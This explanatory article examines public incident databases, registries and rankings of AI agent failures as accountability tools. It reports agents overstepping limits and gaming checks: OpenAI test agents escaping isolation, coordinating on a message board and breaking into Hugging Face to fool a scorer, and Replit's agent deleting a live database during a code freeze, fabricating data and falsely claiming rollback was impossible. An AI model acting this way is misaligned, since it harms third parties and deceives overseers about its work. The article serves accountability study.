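# Public naming and scoring of AI agent failures as an accountability tool

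## What it means to name and score AI agent failures publicly

Public naming and scoring of AI agent failures means publishing what an AI agent did wrong, or how often agents fail in tests, under the name of the company behind them. Some people do this to warn users or teach engineers, and others do it mostly for amusement. Its use as an accountability tool rests on the hope that companies will work harder to prevent failures if they expect to be named. Governments have tried the same approach for decades with restaurants, hospitals, banks and chemical plants. The practice is recent for AI agents, and much of it is done by nonprofits, security firms and hobbyists.

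### Who there is to name

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or code to complete a task, with little step-by-step human direction. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as increasingly able to do professional and personal tasks with limited human involvement. Definitions vary, but most stress autonomy, goal-directedness and the ability to finish long, complex jobs, according to the AI Agent Index website. A person can often catch a chatbot's bad answer before acting on it, whereas an agent may already have acted on its mistake, such as by sending an email, before anyone checks.

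Up to four parties are involved in an agent's work. The developer trains the model. The harness builder writes the software that makes the model an agent by giving it tools, memory and permissions. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* treats this layer as a subject for policy in its own right. The deployer puts the agent to work on real tasks, and the user gives it a particular job. One company can fill all four roles, or they can be split among unrelated parties. If an airline offers a booking agent built on one company's model and another company's harness, and the agent buys a traveller the wrong ticket, it isn't obvious which party a public record should name.

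*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes this supply chain and concludes that no single actor in it fully understands how the whole system works. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act splits duties among the providers of general-purpose models, the providers of AI systems and the deployers. The article also warns that software providers have sometimes pushed risk management onto end users who lack practical control over the risk. Public naming can go wrong in the same way if it puts pressure on a party that cannot fix the fault.

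Publicity about agents comes in three main forms. An incident database, such as the AI Incident Database, catalogues individual events with their sources and usually the names of the parties. A leaderboard ranks models or agents by their results on the same tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, ranks 20 models by the share of test runs in which each cheated. A shame list records or tallies failures, with no matching record of successes, and is meant to embarrass the companies on it. Felony Bench, for instance, counts by company the cases in which AI agents affected outside parties.

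### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Most of the agents involved used an unreleased research model, and a small share used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards included in its customers' versions to measure the most the models could do.

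OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways around both limits, left messages for one another on an improvised message board, and began searching other companies' systems for anything that would help them pass. On Hugging Face they ran code on dozens of servers, obtained some private data and collected credentials. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unauthorised but carried on, while a few declined to take part. The difficulty of the tasks seems to have been a large part of the cause. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board during the attack.

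Hugging Face was the main victim, though it found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI (2026) later added to its post about the incident that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI was in a sense a victim too, since the agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

The order of disclosure is worth having in full:

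- In late May an internal OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was.
- On 16 July Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, that it did not know whose model was involved, and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement.
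- On 19 July an OpenAI security alert flagged odd activity, and the next day staff connected it to Hugging Face.
- On 21 July OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.
- On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and outside investigators published a 91-page analysis, by the page counts in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

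So for five days the public record had a victim and no culprit, and the victim had started that record.

The outside investigators were two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had said in its post of 21 July that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. But the investigators concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. By then the agents had found a way to generate the right answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer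 made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking Hugging Face.

For this second account, the investigators took no payment and spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could redact non-public information, though they state that nothing important to their conclusions was removed except where they marked it. They delegated most of the reading of some 1,300 agent transcripts to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they say they cannot rule out errors or even deception in its analysis. The account's narrow scope is a more important limit. Wijk and colleagues looked at what the agents did and why, but the agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry or planned fixes. Anyone trying to hold the company to account would ask about these, and the public mostly has to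 rely on OpenAI's word for the answers.

Attribution was easy in this case because OpenAI had trained the models, set up the test and run it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* lists the company as both alleged developer and alleged deployer and, alongside Hugging Face, as a harmed party. But customers can learn less from a company's name alone than they might expect. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the tendency can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs in the production ChatGPT harness with its usual instructions. This is OpenAI's own figure, and the word "can" suggests that it is probably at the favourable end of the results. Still, if the gap is anywhere near that size, a failure rate describes a model in a particular harness, and another firm that puts the same model in a poorly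 designed harness could get a much worse agent than ChatGPT's record would suggest.

### From publication to changed conduct

The most developed account of how publicity changes behaviour comes from research on government disclosure rules. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) studies "targeted transparency", in which a government compels companies or agencies to publish standard facts to reduce a specific risk. It describes an "action cycle" in which an organisation discloses something, the people who receive it change their choices, and the organisation notices and responds.

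Publicly naming and scoring AI agent failures works in four steps. Someone, usually outside the company, records and publishes a failure. An audience sees the record. That audience can act on it. The company expects negative consequences and changes what it does. If any step fails, the process stops, and such failures are common. *Full Disclosure* covers eighteen disclosure policies and calls such rules frequently ineffective or counterproductive.

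Fung, Graham and Weil distinguish between a policy that has effects and one that is effective. Nutrition labels on cookies have no effect if shoppers ignore them. If shoppers switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels have had an effect, but not the one Congress wanted. The policy is effective only if people's diets get healthier. The same test applies to an agent leaderboard, which could greatly change how developers train their models without making anyone's agent safer to use.

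According to the book, people use information when it is worth something to them, fits the way they already make decisions, and is easy to understand. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets all three conditions. Factory-by-factory data on toxic releases mostly fails them, since few people looking for a house come across such figures or could turn pounds of a chemical into a level of risk. The same conditions apply to the company, which must care about the audience's reaction, be able to act on it in time, and interpret it correctly. A cereal maker may blame falling sales on a rival's advertising when shoppers were in fact reading the sugar content. Of the eight policies the book examines most closely, only corporate financial reporting and the Los Angeles restaurant grades had become deeply embedded in the decisions of both audiences and companies.

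Companies sometimes act before anyone reacts, which is why the last link refers to an expected cost. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes chemical companies that cut toxic pollution once they had to disclose it, before the public or the press had responded. Someone looking only for lost customers could easily miss this kind of change.

The theory applies only partly to AI agents. The policies in *Full Disclosure* have a legal purpose, designated disclosers, a defined scope, a standard format and an enforcement mechanism, and the book states plainly that they do not work without enforcement. A volunteer database cannot make a company report anything. Outside testers, however, are closer to restaurant inspectors because they run the tests themselves, whereas a pollution register depends on companies to report honestly. The theory is most useful for identifying where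 publicity about agents might fail, and it gives no reason to assume that publicity will work.

The effect of publishing AI agent failures depends on who reads about them. Customers can switch to another supplier, give an agent fewer permissions, or ask for better contract terms. Switching requires a real alternative, and Fung, Graham and Weil remark that a restaurant grade may be of little value in a town with one restaurant. Investors can sell or press managers for changes. Fung, Graham and Weil cite studies in which local anger over pollution turned into pressure through capital markets. Regulators have the strongest powers, since they can investigate, impose penalties and write new rules, and they may first learn of a problem from a public record.

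Staff can object, refuse work or leave. They often know about a weakness before anyone outside does, but managers may not listen. In an article that the AI Incident Database collects on the Hugging Face case, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with top executives months earlier and that the executives ignored them.

Peers, meaning rival companies and outside researchers, can copy a fix or ask awkward technical questions. In July they were quick to ask. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for far more detail, and that John Schulman, a co-founder who had left for another AI company, wanted a transcript of the event. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted thirteen points to explore, and a few days later he was one of the investigators.

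Go-betweens can matter more than any of these audiences when the information is technical, as it usually is with agents. Few Americans who applied for a mortgage looked at the lending data that banks had to publish, but community groups did, and they used it to build public cases against particular banks and negotiate changes. Journalists and safety researchers could do the same for agent failures. Weil and colleagues caution that go-betweens may have their own agendas.

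OpenAI reports that by August it had paused some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold, isolated its test systems more strictly and required automated monitoring of the reasoning of its more capable models. Its own agents had just compromised its research cluster, so it had every reason to make these changes even without publicity. It had also promised further details on 21 July, three days before Forlini reported the calls for them. Public attention probably made it harder for OpenAI to say little, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Working out the effect of publicity alone requires comparing similar organisations that faced different amounts of it, and the best such cases come from outside AI.

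Whether naming and scoring should be used to hold AI companies to account depends on three questions. The first is whether the record is accurate, both in the facts of each event and in the fairness of any count or score. The second is whether publicity changes conduct and, if so, whether it does so in the way the publisher wanted. The third is how much harm the practice does by leading companies to stop reporting failures, raising scores without improving the agents, and exposing publishers to lawsuits.

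## How an agent failure becomes a public record

Someone has to enter an agent failure in a public catalogue, with a date, a source and usually a company's name, before it can put pressure on anyone. Editors decide whether the event qualifies, whether it is already listed, what the agent itself did, who was harmed and who was responsible. They work mostly from press coverage and company statements, and two careful editors can disagree.

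*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 records about events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. It is a useful example of how a failure becomes a public record because it gives the catalogue's rules along with its counts. One record concerns Replit, which sells a browser-based coding platform. Other databases cover the same case, and their accounts differ.

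### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had put the project under a code freeze, meaning nothing in the live system should change, but the agent deleted the live database. It held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent answered that it had run unauthorised commands and panicked when its queries came back empty. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* adds that the agent reportedly made up test results and data, and delayed the recovery by wrongly claiming that a rollback was impossible.

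Much of this account comes from Lemkin's own social media posts, but Replit's chief executive apologised, so the company doesn't seem to dispute its main points. The agent's confession deserves less trust than it got in the headlines, because a language model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question, and the same agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

### Finding candidates and checking the source

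Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, researchers' write-ups, court records and the press. They searched in English, so they probably missed events reported only in other languages. They found 602 candidates. To qualify, an event had to involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority. This requirement excluded deepfakes, audits of biased output and most cases in which someone merely got a chatbot to write something forbidden.

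A record also needs at least one source that the curator has retrieved and a verbatim sentence from it that establishes the event. The curator excluded 52 leads that failed this test from every count. Where the original source was unavailable, the curator could use a secondary report and mark the record as medium confidence; 30 of the 487 records are marked this way.

This procedure checks that a source exists and makes the claim, but not that the claim is true. The project's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), calls the catalogue "a verified registry", but the paper states that an identifier doesn't independently confirm everything in the source. A reader who sees "verified" near a company's name will probably think the claim itself has been confirmed.

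The AI Incident Database is older and much broader. It began in 2018 as a spreadsheet and had grown to 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give those editors five questions:

- Is there a specific event?
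- Can the editor identify an AI system in it?
- Would the harm probably have happened in much the same way without that system?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
- Does at least one source support the essentials?

A near miss counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot behaving dangerously until a worker cuts the power is an incident, but it usually isn't one if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Failures that occur only in testing normally don't qualify either. Editors should prefer regulators' notices, court filings and company disclosures as evidence, then independent reporting, and use a first-hand social media post when nothing else is available. The Replit entry is based on five news articles.

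Anyone can submit incidents, but very few people do most of the work. The AI Incident Database names two incident editors, and one of them, Daniel Atherton, has contributed 902 new incidents. The next-largest total is 156, for all anonymous contributors combined. The catalogue therefore depends heavily on one person's diligence and, presumably, on what that person reads.

Other projects automate most of the work. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that automatically gathers news stories and summarises them with AI. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes "permanent data loss", which is hard to reconcile with the AI Incident Database's account of a delayed recovery. The monitor may have picked up early coverage that relied on the agent's claim about the rollback.

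Reward Hacking in the Wild collects complaints about agents from GitHub issues (bug reports on a code-hosting site), Hacker News, LessWrong and X, and uses a language model to label them. The project's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 of them, leaving out posts from X and any report labelled with a confidence below 0.9. The project's makers describe these as reports, not verified events. The collection can pick up ordinary annoyances that no journalist would cover, but it can also include reports from users who misread what their agent did.

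### Merging duplicate reports

A dramatic failure generates many articles, and counting each one separately would make a company seem to have failed many times. To find duplicates, Kumar and colleagues looked for candidates that shared an identifier, a source or a quotation, had similar titles, or matched on vendor and date. The curator reviewed every proposed match and merged 115 duplicates, which reduced the 602 candidates to 487 records.

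Merging reports prevents double counting, but an attack campaign still gets only one record however many victims it has, so it counts the same as an incident in which one user lost files. A report of a software flaw and a later attack that exploits the flaw can get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question about harm.

The AI Incident Database distinguishes reports from incidents. A second article, a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry about the same event becomes another report under the existing incident. A new event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm is a "variant". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a hard case. A discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against families, which could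 count as one incident or as one for every family. Agents make this choice more common because a popular product can repeat the same mistake for thousands of customers.

Reward Hacking in the Wild counts what users report, so two people who describe the same bug may add two to its total.

### Deciding who acted

Once an event is in, the Agent Incident Registry assigns it one of four causal roles:

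- **The agent acted.** The system itself took the consequential step. This covers 380 records, 124 of them with real harm.
- **The AI was the target.** Somebody attacked or exposed the AI system. There are 69 of these, 29 with real harm.
- **A human acted on the output.** The system produced something and a person then used it. There are 36, and 31 involved real harm.
- **Elicitation only.** Somebody got a response out of the system and nothing further happened. There are two, neither with harm.

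Replit's agent issued the destructive commands itself. This matters for blame, because when a coding assistant only suggests a command and an engineer pastes it into a terminal, the engineer has a chance to stop the damage.

It isn't always clear whether something counts as the agent's action. If an email assistant automatically loads an image from a web address that an attacker has planted, and the request leaks data, the registry treats that as the agent's action because no human made a choice in between. Kumar and colleagues mark 113 records as debatable on this point. The share of agent-acted records with real harm is currently 33%, but it could range from 27% to 42% depending on how they classify those records.

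The registry also grades how independently the agent was working. Replit's agent counts as semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without approval, but while doing a job Lemkin had given it. The grade depends on what the agent did in the event, not on how the company advertises the product. Atherton and McGregor have a similar rule for the AI Incident Database, where a product doesn't get the agent label just because someone calls it "agentic".

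### Separating real harm from demonstrations

The registry counts harm as realised only when a real party suffered a real consequence, as in the Replit case. In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. The researchers called this a "real-world exploit" in their paper, but the registry records it as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

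How an event became public almost settles which side of the line it falls on, as the registry's full catalogue shows.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The registry's best-known figure is that 24% of records, or 81 of 336, involved realised harm. This count excludes self-driving cars and other systems that don't use generative AI, as well as every record in which the agent didn't act.

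The share of records that involve harm depends partly on how much security researchers publish, so it doesn't measure the chance that an agent failure hurts someone. These researchers look for flaws and publish them, usually before anyone gets hurt. The more they publish, the lower the share falls, even if agents in the field behave exactly as before.

Kumar and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing whole websites from the data. The largest single source, an independent security research site called embracethered.com, supplied 75 records, none of which involved harm. Without it, 81 of the remaining 261 records involve harm, or 31%. The ten largest sources together supplied 170 records, about half the group, and only 14 of those involved harm. Without these ten sources, the figure is 67 of 166, or 40%.

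The 40% figure is no more accurate than the 24%, since both describe a collection and the authors offer neither as a corrected estimate. The usual statistical margin around the 24% runs from 20% to 29%, but that calculation treats each record as independent evidence, and records from the same site tend to resemble each other. When the authors instead drew whole websites at random 10,000 times and recalculated the share each time, the range widened to 15–38%.

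Because of the same problem, we can't tell from these records whether more autonomous agents are more dangerous, though they may well be. Harm appears in 8% of records about simple assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are researchers' disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents.

The registry is more reliable for showing what safety tests leave out. InjecAgent is a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and in each one an attacker plants an instruction. No attacker was involved at Replit or in any of the registry's 92 safety failures, so an agent could pass every InjecAgent case and still delete a customer's database during normal use.

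### Reviewing the labels

One curator made or settled the registry's initial labels. A second person then checked all 487 records, but could see the existing labels. This kind of review can catch slips and missing information, but it can't show whether someone starting afresh would have chosen the same labels, because people tend to accept a plausible answer that is already on the page. In an independent review, two people would have labeled the records separately and then compared results. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and report no measure of agreement.

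Annotators will probably disagree about how to classify some incidents. Paeth and colleagues describe one classification scheme for the AI Incident Database whose designers repeatedly refined their definitions and examples. Annotators came closer to agreement but still differed, partly because their personal and cultural experiences differed. Annotators also cannot know some facts, such as whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Even a law requiring companies to report incidents wouldn't fill every gap, because logs can be incomplete or lost.

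### Grading severity

The registry records whether harm occurred but does little to rank its severity. Its sources seldom give enough detail on financial loss or on whether the damage was reversible. They also lack information on how safeguards performed in 390 of the 487 cases.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) does grade incidents. Its *AI Incident Tracker* takes them from the AI Incident Database, scores their severity in ten categories of harm, and rates the confidence of each classification. Machine classification can be imprecise. The label on the Replit entry, drawn from MIT's scheme, is "Lack of capability or robustness", which seems an odd description of an agent that ignored repeated instructions to leave the system alone.

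METR, whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, keeps a catalogue called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It covers 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, whether or not anyone was harmed. METR scores each case on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its job, and on deception, meaning what it did to hide this. Each scale has four tiers based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took active steps that could have fooled a user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence.

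METR's cases come from few sources. Eighteen came from its own tests, where staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions. Companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Anthropic dominates the public cases probably because it documented more of them. An Anthropic model also does part of the grading. Nothing suggests that it favours its maker, but having a second model from another company grade the cases too would be a simple precaution.

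Reward Hacking in the Wild grades reports by the damage done. Its model rated about 79% of them as negligible or minor and 121, or 3.4%, as severe. The project's name is harder to defend, because only 217 reports, or 6%, carry the label "reward hacking". The accompanying essay, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, describes the whole collection as reward hacking, using a wide definition that includes agents that do more than they should. Someone who compares a figure from the essay with one from a narrower test would badly overestimate how often agents cheat.

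The Replit case shows how much a grade can depend on one disputed fact. On that project's scale, a loss is minor if the user can recover from it, significant if recovery is costly, and severe if the harm is irreversible. If the loss was permanent, as the OECD monitor reports, the case is severe. If the agent was wrong about the rollback, as the AI Incident Database reports, the case could be significant or even minor.

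### Naming the parties

The AI Incident Database has separate fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. The developer field covers anyone who built or supplied a material part of the technology, including the company that trained the model, so harness builders are usually listed there. "Alleged" means that the editors are passing on a claim, and the word also has legal uses.

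The AI Incident Database also gives each company a page that groups its incidents by role. When the database introduced these pages, Schwartz (2022), in *User Story Spotlights*, imagined a reader inside the company who wanted to see its incidents and set up a programme to reduce the harm. The *Replit* page lists the deletion under "both Developer and Deployer", which is probably fair, since Replit supplied both the agent and the platform on which it ran. But the entry doesn't name the company that trained the underlying model, so it puts no pressure on that company. Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to infer a developer from a system's style or popularity.

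The entry's company fields also contain products and general categories, such as "vibe coding platform", which the current guide tells editors to move elsewhere. Anyone using those fields to count incidents by company would first have to remove the products and categories.

Attribution gets much harder when several firms are involved. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, and reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its task involved a staging environment, a practice copy of the system, but it used an access token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database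 and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

Each of the four companies could have prevented the damage in a different way:

- Anthropic could train its models to stop and ask before they delete anything important.
- Anysphere could make Cursor demand approval for destructive commands.
- Railway could offer narrower tokens, delay deletions, and keep backups where the same command can't reach them.
- PocketOS could keep powerful tokens away from an agent that is doing routine work.

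So the choice of name determines which of these fixes gets attention. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as alleged developers. It lists PocketOS and its founder, Jer Crane, as alleged deployers, and PocketOS also appears among the victims. Railway's products are listed among the systems involved, but the company isn't in any of the company fields. Yet Railway is the only firm the entry credits with a repair, for helping to recover the data and patching its safeguards. Press headlines simplified this further, and at least one named a "Claude-powered AI coding agent" as the culprit. Crane blamed "systemic failures" among his AI and digital service providers, which seems closer to the truth.

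PocketOS is correctly called a deployer, since it chose to use the agent. But the label groups a small customer with a company that releases an agent to millions of people. A better record would list what each party controlled, especially which permissions the agent had and who granted them. Public sources rarely include this information. The Agent Incident Registry has a field for an agent's tool access, but it is marked "unknown" in all 487 records.

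An incident's title can also suggest a different responsible party than the one listed as its deployer. The AI Incident Database lists Irregular, a testing firm, as the deployer in two incidents that happened during evaluations of Anthropic's models. In one, an agent compromised a real company's production systems. In the other, an agent published a malicious software package that compromised a real security company. Both titles begin with "Claude", so someone skimming the list will think of Anthropic. Both incidents also appear on Irregular's page, and the testing firm may have been better placed to prevent them.

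An older page of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* lists the developer as unknown in almost half of all incidents, probably in part because victims of deepfakes and scams seldom learn which tool the culprit used. A developer whose product is hard to recognise therefore escapes blame more often than one whose product is well known. Among incidents linked to the ten most frequently reported developers, the page attributes 14% to OpenAI and 10% to Meta. These shares are not adjusted for how much people use each company's products.

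Even naming the right company may achieve little. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that having an identifiable responsible party was not associated with better accountability. Many incidents in which a large technology company was both developer and deployer drew few formal responses or none. The strongest demands for a response and for new laws followed incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes. The study can't show that naming has no effect, because the sample depends on what the press chose to cover and the incidents differ in many other ways. It does count against assuming that a company will answer simply because its name is on a public list.

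### Correction and right of reply

The AI Incident Database has the most developed system for replies. A company that appears in an entry can submit a response or contact the editors about one. The database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* states that a response should typically explain what happened, why, and what the company has done or will do about it. Its example is Knightscope, whose security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at a Californian shopping centre in 2016. The company apologised, gave its account of the event and pointed out that its robots had driven more than 25,000 miles without a reported incident. It gave few details about how it would prevent another collision.

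Few companies take up the offer. Richards and colleagues found tagged responses in 48 of the 962 incidents as of March 2025. The tag can also mislead. The Replit entry is labeled "Responded", but the report marked as the response is a Cybernews news article. The October 2026 guide widened the definition of a response to any concrete action taken because of an incident, including a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry, so the tag no longer necessarily means that the company has given its side.

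Replies in this system come after an entry is published, so its first wording matters a good deal. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to write "allegedly" or "reportedly" when facts are disputed, and to keep doing so after a settlement in which the company admits nothing. If a court or regulator formally finds a violation, editors can state it directly.

The Agent Incident Registry corrects records in place and notes the source of each change. Its identifiers are permanent, like the CVE numbers that security specialists use for software flaws, so a record can change without breaking anyone's citation. Enkrypt AI's *Submit an incident* (2026) explains how to send in a new case. Contesting an existing record is harder, because the correction process that Kumar and colleagues planned, which would be independent of their employer, wasn't running when they froze the data in September 2026. Their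 employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they declare. Until the process exists, a company that thinks a record is unfair has to complain to people whose employer may gain from agents looking dangerous.

MIT's tracker directs anyone with a new report to the AI Incident Database, which supplies its underlying facts. A correction there might fix a date or a name, but it wouldn't necessarily change the severity score MIT added. METR's catalogue page gives no procedure for contesting a grade. Most of the catalogue's public cases come from the developers' own documents, so a dispute would more likely concern the grade than the event. Reward Hacking in the Wild invites people it has quoted to ask for removal. That protects the user who wrote the complaint, but the project's page makes no similar offer to the company the user complained about.

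## Why incident counts mislead and how naming affects reporting

Felony Bench ranks AI companies by the number of apparent crimes their agents have committed. In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had 8 each, Meta had 1, and Google and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had none. The site is plainly a joke, but every entry has a source, and it looks enough like a safety ranking that people could use it as one.

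The counting rule can make scores misleading. Each "unique instance" in which an agent affects a third party counts once, and escaping from a sandbox (a sealed test environment) doesn't count by itself. The site leaves out an incident with Moonshot's Kimi K3 for that reason, so Moonshot's score of zero doesn't mean its models had no incidents. The rule can also split one episode into several points. OpenAI got one point for the Hugging Face attack and four more for the accounts its agents compromised at four other companies during the same episode. But Anthropic got only one point when Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one real company in four separate test runs.

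A bigger problem is that 15 of the 17 acts in the table come from disclosures by the companies themselves or by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government tester. Nine were disclosed only by OpenAI or Anthropic, four only by the Institute, and two by both OpenAI and the Institute. The other two come from press reports, one about an Anthropic-powered assistant that cancelled other people's classes on a gym website and one about a Meta model that compromised a company account. So the two companies at the top of the table are also the ones that published the most about themselves. A company that never looked through its logs and never gave the Institute a model to test could have scored zero even if its agents were much worse.

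### What a published count is made of

A simple formula shows why the count and the danger can come apart:

published incidents = runs × failure rate × share detected × share disclosed

A customer or regulator would like to know an agent's failure rate, but an incident count also depends on the number of runs (attempts by the agent at a task), how hard the company looks for failures, and how much it discloses.

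| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 500 |
| Share detected | 80% | 20% |
| Failures detected | 80 | 100 |
| Share disclosed | 50% | 5% |
| Published incidents | 40 | 5 |

Company A looks eight times worse than Company B by incident count, although B's agents fail five times as often. The comparison is wrong by a factor of 40 because A detects four times as large a share of its failures and discloses ten times as large a share of what it detects. Dividing by the number of runs doesn't correct this, since both companies have a million runs.

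Suppose B started to monitor and disclose as well as A does. Its incident count would rise from 5 to 200 without any additional failures, and the press would presumably report a surge. This gives B's managers a strong reason not to make the change.

The formula assumes that only the company can find and publish its failures. If outsiders independently uncover 10% of whatever each company has left unpublished, A's total rises to 46 and B's to about 55, which puts them in the correct order. The totals are equal at about 8%, and below that, keeping quiet is still an advantage. A fairly modest amount of outside investigation can remove that advantage, at least with these made-up numbers.

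Anthropic's disclosures show how uncertain incident counts are. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. None of the three organisations had contacted Anthropic about the activity, and the two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. These incidents account for three of Anthropic's eight points on Felony Bench, and probably nobody would have counted them if the company hadn't searched its own records.

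The search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, when it was gathering transcripts for METR and discovered some it had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Anthropic later reported that this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. That gives some reassurance about the share of incidents detected, though a Claude model did much of the checking on other Claude models.

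The failure rate depends on which runs are included in the denominator. The three original incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. But that denominator includes every run in which Claude might have reached the internet, and Anthropic doesn't say how many had an open connection. In a test Anthropic built to recreate one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but the first measures how often things went wrong across a large testing programme, while the second measures how a model behaves once a particular mistake has put it in a risky situation.

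### The September 2026 disclosures

By late September 2026 the public had several totals to choose from, and they differed by a factor of roughly a thousand.

The low figure came from a Reuters article, *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026), which quoted an estimate from a person briefed on OpenAI's review that the company had found roughly two dozen incidents by the middle of the month. More than 15 had become public since July. The number was still rising as staff read through old logs, and OpenAI expected the review to take months.

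The high figure came a day later from Axios, where Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The same day, the AI critic Gary Marcus put the number in the headline of *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) and presented it as an update on the "dozens" that people had heard about from OpenAI.

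The two figures measure different things, so the second wasn't really an update of the first. The Axios total covers more than one company and includes failed attempts, and some of the testing resembled red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Most of the episodes had no known real-world harm, and the figure comes from unnamed sources who expected it to grow. Calling it a "toll" makes it sound like a casualty count. Marcus's question about the remaining episodes is fair, since "most" could still leave many harmful cases among tens of thousands.

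Large totals are also to be expected given how many tests companies run. Mills notes that the big companies do hundreds of thousands of runs or more. In one set of tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Anthropic had designed those tests so that escaping was the only way to solve the task, so 1.5% would be a poor estimate for ordinary work. Still, a company can reach a five-figure total simply by testing more, even with a rate that most people would call low.

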